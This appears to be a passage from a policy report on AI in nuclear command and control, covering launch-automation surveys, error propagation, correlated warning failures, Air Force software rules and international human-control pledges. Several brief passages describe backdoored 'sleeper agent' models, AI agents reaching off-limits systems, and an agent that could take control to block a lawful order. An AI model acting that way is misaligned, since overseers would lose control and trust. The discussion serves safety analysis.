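A ruler who fears a coup may also be less willing to delegate launch decisions to officers. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) adds that a government might automate because it expected to lose a fast conventional war. NTI's *Risky Business* reports an earlier warning from Horowitz that fear of such a defeat could lead leaders to automate even a first strike. A government might want automation for these reasons, but its sensors would be no more reliable. Mobile launchers, better-hidden submarines and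 protected communications would reduce the same fears without giving software the launch decision. However, a poor state may be unable to afford them, and they would be less reassuring if a rival were getting better at finding launchers.

### Automated threats in survey experiments

Automation might also help a government that is trying to take something. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Political scientists compare such a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz studied whether handing the launch to a computer would have a similar effect.

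They ran three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, President Putin then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, he kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. Participants in both versions read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and those in the second also read that the system was switched on.

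The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacked | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
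| Support for attacking anyway | Lower; 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | Slightly lower, not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

In the first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the later two surveys, which made the contrast weaker and the test harder. Because the sample of Members of Parliament was small, they also had each member read both versions, in random order. A difference of nine percentage points in that group of 117 is about ten people.

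The politicians' answers are odd, because automation made them less willing to fight without making them think a nuclear attack much more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The surveys did not test either explanation. The 2025 paper also tested a vague warning that did not mention nuclear use. The politicians put the chance of a nuclear attack at 34.3 percent after that warning, 38.5 percent after an explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1 percent after an automated one, so most of the rise in perceived danger came from making the threat explicit.

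In their August 2026 War on the Rocks article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". They report that the public's belief rose by over 13 points in a sample of over 1,000, so they are probably referring to the second survey. They also raise a problem that the experiments avoided by telling participants that the system was real. In a real crisis, a rival might doubt that the system existed, because a government is unlikely to show a rival its launch software and has good reason to bluff. Such doubts could make the effect smaller.

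The surveys measured what people believed about a threat, so they are not evidence that automated launch would be safe. The public believed the automated threat was more likely to be carried out and more likely to go off by mistake. Both beliefs are reasonable, because automation that prevents a leader from backing down also prevents the leader from stopping a launch after a false alarm. In the scenario, a Russian radar operator who mistook a NATO training flight for an attack would have had no chance to correct the error before the missile launched.

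### Why agreement on launch settles little else

Almost nobody in public debate wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls this "low-hanging fruit", because national leaders are unlikely to want to give up that power. Chris McGuire, the former State Department specialist, told ChinaTalk that when he proposed an American commitment in 2021, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would do such a thing in the first place. Shanahan likewise thinks automated launch authority is "relatively easy to proscribe", unlike AI's subtler risks.

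The reasons for not letting a machine make the launch decision do not apply as well to other tasks. O'Brien quotes an IBM training document from the 1970s that said a computer can never be accountable and so must never make a management decision. This is a strong objection to letting software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but it has little bearing on using software to predict when a gearbox will fail.

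O'Brien wants more automation in intelligence. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, at a nuclear storage site in the Soviet Arctic and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. He thinks software might have connected them almost at once. McGuire goes further and wants AI throughout NC3, including in early warning, where Scharre opposes it. All three would keep the launch decision with people, but that agreement does not settle what software should do in early warning.

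Even the rule that a human must decide is less clear than it sounds. A president who adopted Lowther and McGiffin's system could claim to have obeyed the rule because he had chosen every response himself, perhaps years earlier, and had left software to determine only when to use them.

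## How an AI used in one function affects the others

Even if people make every launch decision, they rely on readiness figures, satellite pictures and intelligence assessments that AI may have shaped. Shanahan therefore wants governments to examine the AI in conventional weapons, sensors and information networks as well as in NC3. An error in any of them could spread through connected systems and reach leaders who don't know that AI played a part. Under this proposal, officials would map these influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and give the results to senior civilian and military leaders.

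In his 2025 article, he argues from how the systems connect and describes no case in which an AI error reached a nuclear decision. He also concedes that some of the effects may differ little from those of earlier technology. A typing mistake can also spread from a readiness report into a war plan. But a program, unlike a clerk working on one report, can make the same mistake in every office that uses it. How far an error spreads depends on the route it takes and what could stop it along the way.

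### Outputs that become inputs

Staff in nuclear operations constantly pass results from one office to the next, and caveats get lost on the way. Suppose an imagery program estimates a 70 percent chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher. A database records "launcher" because its form has no space for a percentage. A language model then writes that a launcher has left its base. Every program worked as designed, but the final reader can't see that there was a 30 percent chance the vehicle was something else.

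One output can also reach analysts by two paths and look like two pieces of evidence. Suppose analysts think there is a 1 percent chance that a rival is preparing its missiles. They then receive a report that is 20 times as likely to appear if the rival is preparing as if it is not, which raises the chance to about 17 percent. If an imagery summary and a separate warning index both draw on that report, and the analysts treat them as independent, they will count the report twice and put the chance at about 80 percent.

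The usual proposal for preventing this is to label anything AI helped produce. Shanahan would require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. He points out that AI output written for other purposes can enter nuclear planning without attribution. To correct the mistaken 80 percent, the label would have to identify the original picture or intercept rather than read only "AI-assisted", so that whoever combined the two reports could see that they shared a source.

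Detailed labels could work well in planning that takes weeks. They would be less useful in a crisis, when an officer has to reduce 40 reports to one page and will probably drop the labels to save space. Even if the officer keeps them, Shanahan expects there may be no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence. The labels would therefore be most useful earlier, to the analyst who merges the reports. They also become less useful as AI spreads, because readers can't use them to decide which pages to doubt if every page has one.

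### A fault shared by two warning channels

The attack-warning calculation assumed that the satellite and radar channels make mistakes independently. Their mistakes would not be independent if both channels used the same model, learned from the same simulated attacks, or received a faulty update from the same supplier. Even rare common-cause failures like these can ruin the value of a second sensor.

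On the earlier figures, 100 million events include one real attack, which each channel has a 99 percent chance of detecting, and about 100 harmless events that each channel mistakes for one. If the errors are independent, an alarm from both is genuine more than 99.9 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the second channel repeats 5 percent of the first channel's false alarms. The two channels then agree on five false alarms and 0.98 real attacks:

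chance that an alarm from both is genuine = 0.98 / (0.98 + 5) ≈ 16 percent

| Share of one channel's false alarms that the other repeats | False alarms from both, per 100 million events | Chance that an alarm from both is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| None, except by chance | 0.0001 | About 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | About 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | About 91% |
| 1% | 1 | About half |
| 5% | 5 | About 16% |
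| 100% | 100 | About 1% |

Each channel is as accurate as before, so engineers who tested them separately would find nothing wrong. They would have to measure how often the channels fail together. To be 95 percent confident that the shared portion of false alarms is below 5 percent, they would need to examine 59 false alarms from one channel and find that the other had repeated none. For a limit of 0.01 percent, they would need about 30,000 false alarms, again with none repeated.

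In a crisis that made an attack a thousand times more likely, the same two channels would be correct about 99.5 percent of the time despite their shared errors. But the crisis would probably also increase the portion of errors they share, which would lower that figure. Jamming, damaged sensors and deception would expose both channels to conditions that neither had met in training.

Using a separate model for each channel is only a partial remedy, because separate models can still make the same mistakes. The experiments on altered images showed that the same alteration can cause errors in independently built models. Two products with different names may also run on the same commercial model. Federation of American Scientists background material for the 2025 workshop mentions "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave normally until a hidden trigger makes them act harmfully. If an attacker planted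 such a trigger in a widely used model, every tool built on that model might carry it.

Contractors can also cause several systems to fail together. Wehsener and colleagues cite the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software, reaching many organisations at once. Buying the satellite software from one company and the radar software from another gives little protection if both companies use the same compromised supplier.

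The case that two warning systems are independent is more convincing when they use different methods as well as coming from different makers. For example, a government could run a learned model on the satellite data and keep older rule-based software on the radar data. A further check doesn't have to be very good, provided it is separate. In the 5 percent case, suppose officers also telephone the radar site, and the call confirms 99 percent of real attacks but also 1 percent of false alarms. An alarm that passes all three checks would be genuine about 95 percent of the time. The officer at the site would have to look at the raw radar returns, because reading out the same software's result would add no new information.

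### Conventional systems that also serve nuclear forces

Many of the systems that supply nuclear commanders with information, such as the infrared warning satellites and Maven, mainly serve conventional forces. Shanahan argues that even Maven's computer vision, or a language model that helps staff define a military problem, can amplify other influences on a nuclear decision.

The boundary may become less clear as governments replace old equipment. Wehsener and colleagues expect the next generation of NC3 to work more closely with conventional command networks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes AI as acting across nuclear systems rather than as a separate piece of hardware inside them. It cites the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where AI already supports many of the tasks that could influence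 a nuclear crisis, such as intelligence analysis and targeting.

Sharing software can do harm even if the software works. Battlefield users accept more false reports in return for speed, so engineers might reasonably make the satellite software more sensitive for them. Nuclear warning officers would then receive more false alarms. An adversary could also exploit the connection. Shanahan gives the example of a forged recording of a political leader speaking about a crisis. If a conventional intelligence tool collected the recording as evidence of intent, the recording could enter a nuclear assessment without anyone attacking NC3.

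Engineers can isolate a nuclear network by connecting it to no other network, but this isn't practical for warning or planning, which depend on outside data. They can instead use a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at the sending end and only a receiver at the nuclear end. Data can enter the nuclear network through the link but can't leave through it, so an intruder on the conventional side gets no replies from the computers inside, and an intruder inside can't use the link to send out stolen plans.

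These barriers give good protection against outside control and theft, though Stuxnet showed that they can fail. They give almost no protection against false information, since a one-way link that carries imagery reports will deliver wrong reports along with correct ones. The link may even make an error harder to correct, because a planner inside the network cannot use it to request the original photograph.

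Separate processing would help more. A government could send the same raw satellite data to two programs, one adjusted for the speed needed on the battlefield and the other for the certainty needed in nuclear warning. Changes to the battlefield program would then not affect nuclear warning. A fault in the satellite would still affect both, and the government would have to pay for two programs and keep people who understand each of them.

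### How a tool acquires new uses

AI can also spread from one function to another because people find it useful. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that models don't have to act on their own to "bleed into other nodes" of the command system. As AI becomes routine, staff may use its analyses for unintended purposes. The Federation of American Scientists background paper adds that AI may enter core NC3 systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it.

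A spare-parts program could plausibly come to affect a war plan without any change to its code. In its first year, mechanics use its forecasts to order pumps. Base commanders then start checking the forecasts each morning, and a headquarters adds them to a display of missile readiness. Eventually planners use the displayed figure to decide how many weapons to assign to a target. A forecast that is wrong about 20 of 400 missiles, which would once have led to a few unnecessary pump orders, now affects the war plan.

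The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) calls it "function creep" when a support tool moves towards higher-risk decisions. It proposes "explicit firebreaks", which would require new review, new testing and new policy authorisation before any such move. The Federation offers this as an option for discussion, and the more than 60 participants in the February 2026 roundtable that preceded the paper did not necessarily endorse it.

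The case for new testing is strong. Several people at the roundtable described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. Ten years of accurate pump forecasts would therefore be weak evidence that a model could judge the readiness of a whole missile force. Participants also wanted evaluators to test the people and the AI together, since a mechanic who inspects the pump and a planner who sees only a percentage will catch different errors.

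A firebreak works best when the new use requires a visible technical change, such as a connection to a planning database, because administrators can refuse the connection until the review is complete. It works badly when an officer copies a number into a slide, which requires no such change. Software could print the permitted use beside every figure, for example "for ordering parts only". Planning software could then reject figures with that restriction, but someone could still type the number in by hand.

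The Federation describes the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy as "AI-First" and aimed at faster adoption. A commander who already has a working tool and orders to use more AI may see a new review as needless delay. For a firebreak to hold, a reviewer with the power to reject the tool should probably not work for the person who wants it.

### Agents that cross networks

An AI agent with access to several functions can connect them by itself. If an agent that searches maintenance records can also open planning files, it may use them because they help with its assigned task, even if it isn't seeking power. Shanahan expects that enforcing what advanced agents must not do will be much harder than directing them towards particular tasks, though he considers both essential.

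Participants in the 2025 workshop suggested using isolated networks and preserving certain hardware designs to keep agents from spreading. Someone also raised the possibility that an agent could take control and prevent a nuclear launch. An agent that could block a lawful order would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement, and an adversary might learn to trigger it.

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that agents being tested had reached external systems that were supposed to be off limits. An agent can do this only if some path leads out, so the incidents are strong evidence against relying on software restrictions alone on a connected computer. They also give engineers reason to check whether a network they believe is closed really is. They are much weaker evidence about a network with no physical path to the outside, which an agent could enter only if someone brought it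 in, perhaps in an update or on a portable drive.

Physical isolation cuts a network off from the outside world, but it does not separate the computers within the network from one another. Suppose that one isolated network holds readiness records, war plans and message software. If staff installed an AI agent there for maintenance, it might be able to reach all three. To prevent this, engineers would have to give the agent an account that opened only the maintenance records, and preferably put the message software on separate machines.

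Isolation also makes AI harder to test and repair. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many nuclear uses of AI will probably be specialised, secret or cut off from other networks, so the government may need new ways for developers, operators and evaluators to work together securely. Developers who found a dangerous fault in a model's public version might not know that an isolated copy existed. Each update to correct the isolated copy could also bring something harmful into its network.

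### How the Air Force separates critical software

The most detailed public rules for keeping software functions apart are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022). They apply to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, to authorise or monitor its use, or to make it safe. They centre on the "critical signal", an action or piece of information that helps to ready a weapon for use or return it to a safe state.

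The office responsible for a weapon system must trace each critical signal from the person who starts it to its effect on the weapon. It lists every component along that path and what each could do to the signal. If a component only passes along an encrypted signal that it cannot read or meaningfully alter, the Air Force does not treat it as affecting the signal. Message-routing software could in principle stay outside the critical group for the same reason.

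Developers then have to isolate the critical functions from everything else. The Air Force recommends that different software components share no memory, so that a fault in one cannot overwrite another's data. Developers can put the components on separate single-core processors, or use an operating system that strictly divides the memory. Using separate cores of one processor is not enough, because the cores generally share memory. Developers may not use general-purpose computers in any component that affects a critical signal.

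The rules also give developers a reason to keep the functions separate. Any program, however trivial, that shares undivided memory with critical software should undergo the same examination as that software. A separate organisation carries out this examination, called a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, and looks for sabotage as well as honest mistakes. It keeps its test methods secret from the developers, who must wait at least three years before hiring its staff for the same programme. At the end, the examiners should compare their verified copy with the delivered software bit by bit.

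The Air Force requires a person to start every launch or release, which in AI terms means keeping a human in the loop. The software may send the final irreversible signal only after two distinct human actions that an operator cannot perform by accident, such as prearming the weapon and authorising its use. Designers should avoid a system that automatically prearms a weapon unless someone stops it.

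A learned model would struggle to meet these standards. Freezing its values would satisfy the rule that software must not modify its own instructions. But the Department of the Air Force counts parameters and data files that affect a weapon's operation as software, and it expects source code to be easy for examiners to understand and audit. Examiners could read the short program that runs a neural network, but they could not tell what its millions of learned values mean. Developers also may not use commercial software unless they can obtain and fully review its source code. Another rule allows software to repair authorisation codes only by fixed mathematical methods, which would exclude a generative model that predicted the missing characters.

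This barrier separates functions more convincingly than any of the others, but it covers only the last part of the chain. The list of covered functions does not include attack warning or intelligence analysis. Software for planning aircraft missions is exempt because a person enters the targeting data into the weapon system. If an AI planning tool suggested the wrong coordinates and an officer typed them in, the certified software would protect those coordinates from alteration and guide the weapon to the wrong place.

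The rules for navigation contain an idea that would be useful in attack warning. If a weapon system combines two independent navigation sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and a device that measures its own motion, the Air Force may excuse the sources from one kind of independent evaluation. The software that combines them would most likely need the full cross-check analysis, because a fault there could defeat both sources at once. By the same reasoning, a program that merges satellite and radar data into one judgement of an attack deserves closer examination than the programs that process each separately.

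An update to ordinary equipment could also introduce AI. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFMAN 91-118* (2020) treats unmodified commercial equipment as certified when crews use it as intended, but requires the nuclear safety office to approve changes that could affect its software. This requirement should catch an AI feature added later if someone notices and reports it.

The software rules may have changed. Specialists met in June 2025 to rewrite them, and the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) listed publication as expected later that year. According to Air Force Materiel Command, the aims included better safety criteria and more flexibility for development programmes. More flexibility about programming languages would have little effect on the separation, but looser rules on shared memory or readable code would weaken it.

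### An error from a satellite picture to a briefing

This example is hypothetical. During a tense week, heavy snow falls on a rival's missile base, and twelve large snow ploughs leave the garage. An American imagery model that has processed few images of such vehicles identifies them as mobile missile launchers. There are so many images to review that the report goes out before an analyst has opened this one.

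| Stage | What happens to the error | Barrier at that stage | Would it stop the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | The model reports twelve launchers leaving the base | A second, independent model | Perhaps, if it uses radar; less likely if it learned from similar photographs |
| Transfer | The report enters a secret network | Isolation with a one-way link | No, because the link exists to carry such reports |
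| Warning summary | A language model writes "missile dispersal under way", and a separate warning index rises because of the same report | Labels that identify the original picture | Yes, if the person combining the reports reads them |
| Planning | Software marks the garrisons as empty and changes the order of targets | A rule that no option may change until an analyst has checked the picture | Yes, if the software enforces the rule |
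| Briefing | The president hears that two sources indicate dispersal | Labels, and questions from advisers | Only if someone asks where the two reports came from |

The table omits certified weapon software because no one has tried to use a weapon. If the president ordered a strike, the software would check whether the order was authorised, but not whether the launchers existed.

More likely, he moves American bombers to dispersal airfields as a precaution. The rival detects the move and sends its real launchers out of their garrisons. The next day's pictures show launchers on the roads, so the original report appears to have been right. Shanahan warns of "tightly coupled feedback loops" among American systems, but this loop runs through a foreign government, so no barrier inside the American network could break it.

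This error is easiest to stop at the start, when an analyst who opened the picture might recognise a snow plough within a minute. Labels and limits on use could still contain the error later, but both depend on someone checking the evidence, which is harder once the report has become a sentence in a summary.

### The case that existing safeguards are enough

Someone who trusts the present system could reply that its designers expected parts of it to fail. It has different kinds of sensors, duplicate communications and officers who question what they see. If an error had to pass four independent checks, each of which catches 70 percent of errors, fewer than 1 percent of errors would get through. The false alarm caused by a faulty chip in June 1980 supports this view, because staff recognised it as false within minutes.

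Old equipment also helps, because an AI agent cannot take over a device that cannot run it, and Wehsener and colleagues point out that many American systems are still analogue. Former officials at the 2025 workshop described slow budgets and a culture of avoiding risks with NC3. Others there disagreed about the culture and thought that leaders often accept AI more readily than their subordinates do. Some players in tabletop exercises also discounted AI advice, which offers some reassurance about human review.

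This reply is persuasive about launch but weaker about information. The imagery and planning tools that shape a briefing are often the newest in the system, so old equipment in missile silos does not protect against them. Modernisation will also remove some old barriers, and Wehsener and colleagues expect it to bring new vulnerabilities. They suggest that wide use of automation in intelligence may eventually overcome today's distrust of AI.

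In June 1980, conflicting displays helped staff recognize a false warning of attack. If a shared model had misread the evidence, every post might have displayed the same convincing attack. The four checks would then succeed or fail together, letting through 30 percent of errors instead of fewer than 1 percent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes a similar point about safety reviews, which have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately. It acknowledges that nuclear-armed states have avoided using nuclear weapons for decades, though with many close calls.

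Governments could test the disagreement by planting false reports in exercises and counting how many reached the leader's briefing. If none of 20 false reports got through, the true rate could still be almost 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If none of 60 got through, that upper limit would fall below 5 percent. Shanahan considers exercises crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

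## What governments have ruled out and what they have left open

Governments with nuclear weapons have promised several times that people will stay in control of them, but the promises do not all cover the same things. A promise about "the decision to use" nuclear weapons concerns a leader's final choice, while one about "informing" that decision could also apply to the satellite software, intelligence summaries and strike options that come before it.

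### The promise of 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the widest promise of any nuclear-armed states in July 2022, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They undertook to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They didn't mention AI, so the promise applies equally to rule-based automation. "Executing" covers force direction. "Informing" could cover attack warning, intelligence and the planning behind a president's options, and perhaps even maintenance, if a readiness figure was critical to the decision.

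The promise's scope depends on the word "critical", which the governments did not define. Suppose a learned filter discards thousands of heat signals per second before NORAD's commander reports high confidence in an attack. Using the filter would break the promise if discarding a signal is a critical action, because nobody can take part in each discard, but not if only the commander's report is critical. Even on that narrower reading, the promise bars the three governments from letting software send a leader an attack assessment that no officer had made.

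In the same paper, the governments also promised a process that gives leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". If an AI tool speeds up every step and commanders then expect a faster answer, the governments could break this promise even if a person still approves everything.

The United States included the "informing and executing" sentence in the February 2023 version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but removed it from the version it opened to other states that November. The removal did not cancel the 2022 promise, but it meant that the dozens of governments that endorsed the declaration made no nuclear commitment by doing so.

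### The sentence agreed with China

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement is much narrower than the 2022 paper, although *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes it as an echo of that paper. A leader who receives an AI-generated warning and picks from an AI-written list of options has still made the decision. The statement doesn't mention execution either, although a government would clearly break it by letting software launch weapons without an order.

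According to War on the Rocks (2026), a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. If that account is right, the danger came from false information, which a promise about "informing" could cover. The Lima sentence would not have applied, because nobody had given a machine a nuclear decision to make.

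The sentence still has value because China had not joined the 2022 paper, and a short text that both presidents accept is easier to repeat and build on than a longer one that only one side accepts.

### What Congress wrote into law

American law is more specific about execution and more open to AI elsewhere. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, first lists AI's opportunities as stronger security for strategic communications and early-warning networks, more efficient planning that reduces the risk of collateral damage, and better modelling of how weapons function. It then sets a US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through how the weapons function, the checking of messages from command authorities, or a loss of the "positive human actions" needed to carry out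 a president's decision.

All three concern the weapon or the order, and none concerns whether the president was well informed. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says the policy allows AI in early-warning capabilities. This goes slightly beyond the act's wording, since the "security" of a warning network may mean only protection against hackers. But Congress did not forbid using AI to judge warnings, so Encode's reading is fair. The section also sets no test, reporting duty or penalty, so an official who ignored it would face consequences only if someone in Congress or the Pentagon objected.

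### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico, "demands" human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. On its face this covers far more than a launch decision, because NC3 also includes message routing and missile warning. Another, narrower paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

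The resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

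Britain and France opposed a text in which the Assembly took note of their own "informing and executing" promise. The text attributed that promise to those two countries and left out the United States, without explaining why. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, the three Western governments said they could not support a text that ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3. The text mentioned benefits only for disarmament and its verification. China's reasoning was similar to that of the Western governments. Pakistan objected that the text overlooked nuclear risks from AI outside NC3 and differences in how states manage their systems and how much they disclose.

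Some non-nuclear states also had doubts. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an unofficial automatic transcript, records that Switzerland supported the text but complained that it did not address what human control requires in the nuclear field. Japan abstained, saying that risks and opportunities needed a better balance. Egypt voted in favour but regretted how much Mexico had given up to seek nuclear-armed states' support, which it did not get.

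The American government has also become more wary of international rules on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a broad resolution in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

The table compares the four texts by function. It shows the widest reasonable reading of each, which a government may not share.

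| Function | France, Britain and the US, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Section 1638 | UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Only if critical to a decision | Not covered | AI welcome for modelling weapons | Covered where it is part of NC3 |
| Planning | Covered if critical to informing | Not covered | AI welcome for efficiency | Covered where it is part of NC3 |
| Situation monitoring, including attack warning | Covered if critical to informing | Not covered | AI welcome for network security | Covered where it is part of NC3 |
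| Decision-making | Covered | Covered | Assumes that the president decides | Covered; software may not start a decision |
| Force direction | Covered | Not mentioned | Covered, including the checking of orders | Covered |

### The accounts of September 2026

When President Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September 2026, the two governments described the results differently. The United States, as quoted in War on the Rocks, said they had agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China said they could continue their dialogue on AI, and that "AI must be kept under human control".

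Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons. The Chinese sentence is the broadest of the official formulas, since it applies to every use of AI, but it is too broad to give a warning officer or planner any guidance. The American passage contains no promise about control. An incident channel could still help in a nuclear crisis, for instance if an American agent escaped from a test and reached a Chinese military network. The agreement has no means of verification or enforcement.

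### Russia's position

Russia has published no comparable statement about AI and "informing". In October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) told other governments at the UN that it attached great importance to military AI. It referred them to Russia's written contribution to a report by the UN Secretary-General for its position, and said it was interested in a substantive discussion at "relevant international fora". Russia opposed the nuclear resolution, according to researchers at RSIS, because it thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up.

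Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. It also lists reliable data about a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. Russia could accept the Lima sentence without changing that doctrine. It would find a promise about "informing" harder to accept, because that would raise the question of what software had helped to judge the data reliable.

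### What Strategic Command says it is doing

American commanders' stated plans for AI mostly concern information. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of STRATCOM as saying in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". The commander also saw potential for integrating conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. In March 2026 his successor said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, "enabling the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams".

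Using AI to analyse and interpret data doesn't conflict with the Lima sentence or section 1638. Whether it fits the 2022 promise depends on what analysts do with the AI's interpretation. The command can fairly claim human involvement if they examine the evidence behind it before passing it on, but the claim is weak if they only forward it. The quotation doesn't prove that AI is used in the nuclear system, because STRATCOM also does non-nuclear work and "integral to the mission" could describe staff software.

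STRATCOM has acknowledged the problem. Saltini and Pan quote General Cotton, its commander in 2024, as saying that research was needed on cascading effects, unexpected behaviour and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". He described the risk more candidly than any of the official promises do, but he was calling for research and did not commit STRATCOM to any limit.

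### Red lines and command networks

The simplest further step would be to ban AI from named functions. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball asks the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The Future of Life Institute's literature review goes beyond launch and suggests that governments consider strict rules for early warning.

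Two proposals from September 2026 address attacks on command networks rather than what a state installs in its own. Both came out of a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and Chinese governments don't use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

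The official promises all concern a state's control over its own weapons, so they don't cover an AI agent that enters another state's systems. If an American agent accidentally entered a Chinese warning network, humans would still decide whether to use American weapons. But Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or the start of an attack.

Jiang therefore proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, on which one side could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Experience with the existing hotline is discouraging, because Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A hotline for events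 that unfold in minutes would need an officer with permission to answer and say that the incident is being investigated.

### What anyone could check

Saltini and Pan point out that there is no simple way to verify a promise of human control. Missiles are easier to check. Under New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile. But an inspector who found no forbidden software in a warning centre would know little about what was running there the next day, because the operators could install it overnight. The operators would also be reluctant to show anyone the real software, since a rival who learned how it recognises an attack might learn how to hide one.

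A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, could show that a computer was still running an approved copy. It would not show what the program did or whether there was a second computer in the next room.

The table separates what an inspector from the same government, with full access, could check from what a rival could learn from outside.

| Proposal | An inspector with full access | A rival |
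|---|---|---|
| Banning AI from named functions | Which software is running and what it feeds | Published rules and some purchases |
| Human authority over cyberattacks on command networks | Records of who approved an operation | That an attack took place, perhaps, but not who approved it |
| A hotline for AI incidents | Staffing and written permission to answer | Whether the other side answers |
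| A risk assessment framework | Test results, which the inspector could repeat | That the government says it tests |
| Fail-safe reviews | The findings and whether officials acted on them | That a review took place, and any published summary |
| A limit on the probability of accidental launch | The calculation and the data behind it | A number that rests on secret data |

A hotline gives a rival the most direct evidence, because either side can test it with a call. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, although neither could inspect the other's command system. War on the Rocks recommends judging the new US–Chinese dialogue as a confidence-building measure like this, a more modest standard than arms control. Such measures are easy to abandon, but a rival can at least notice when the other side stops sharing information.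 In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

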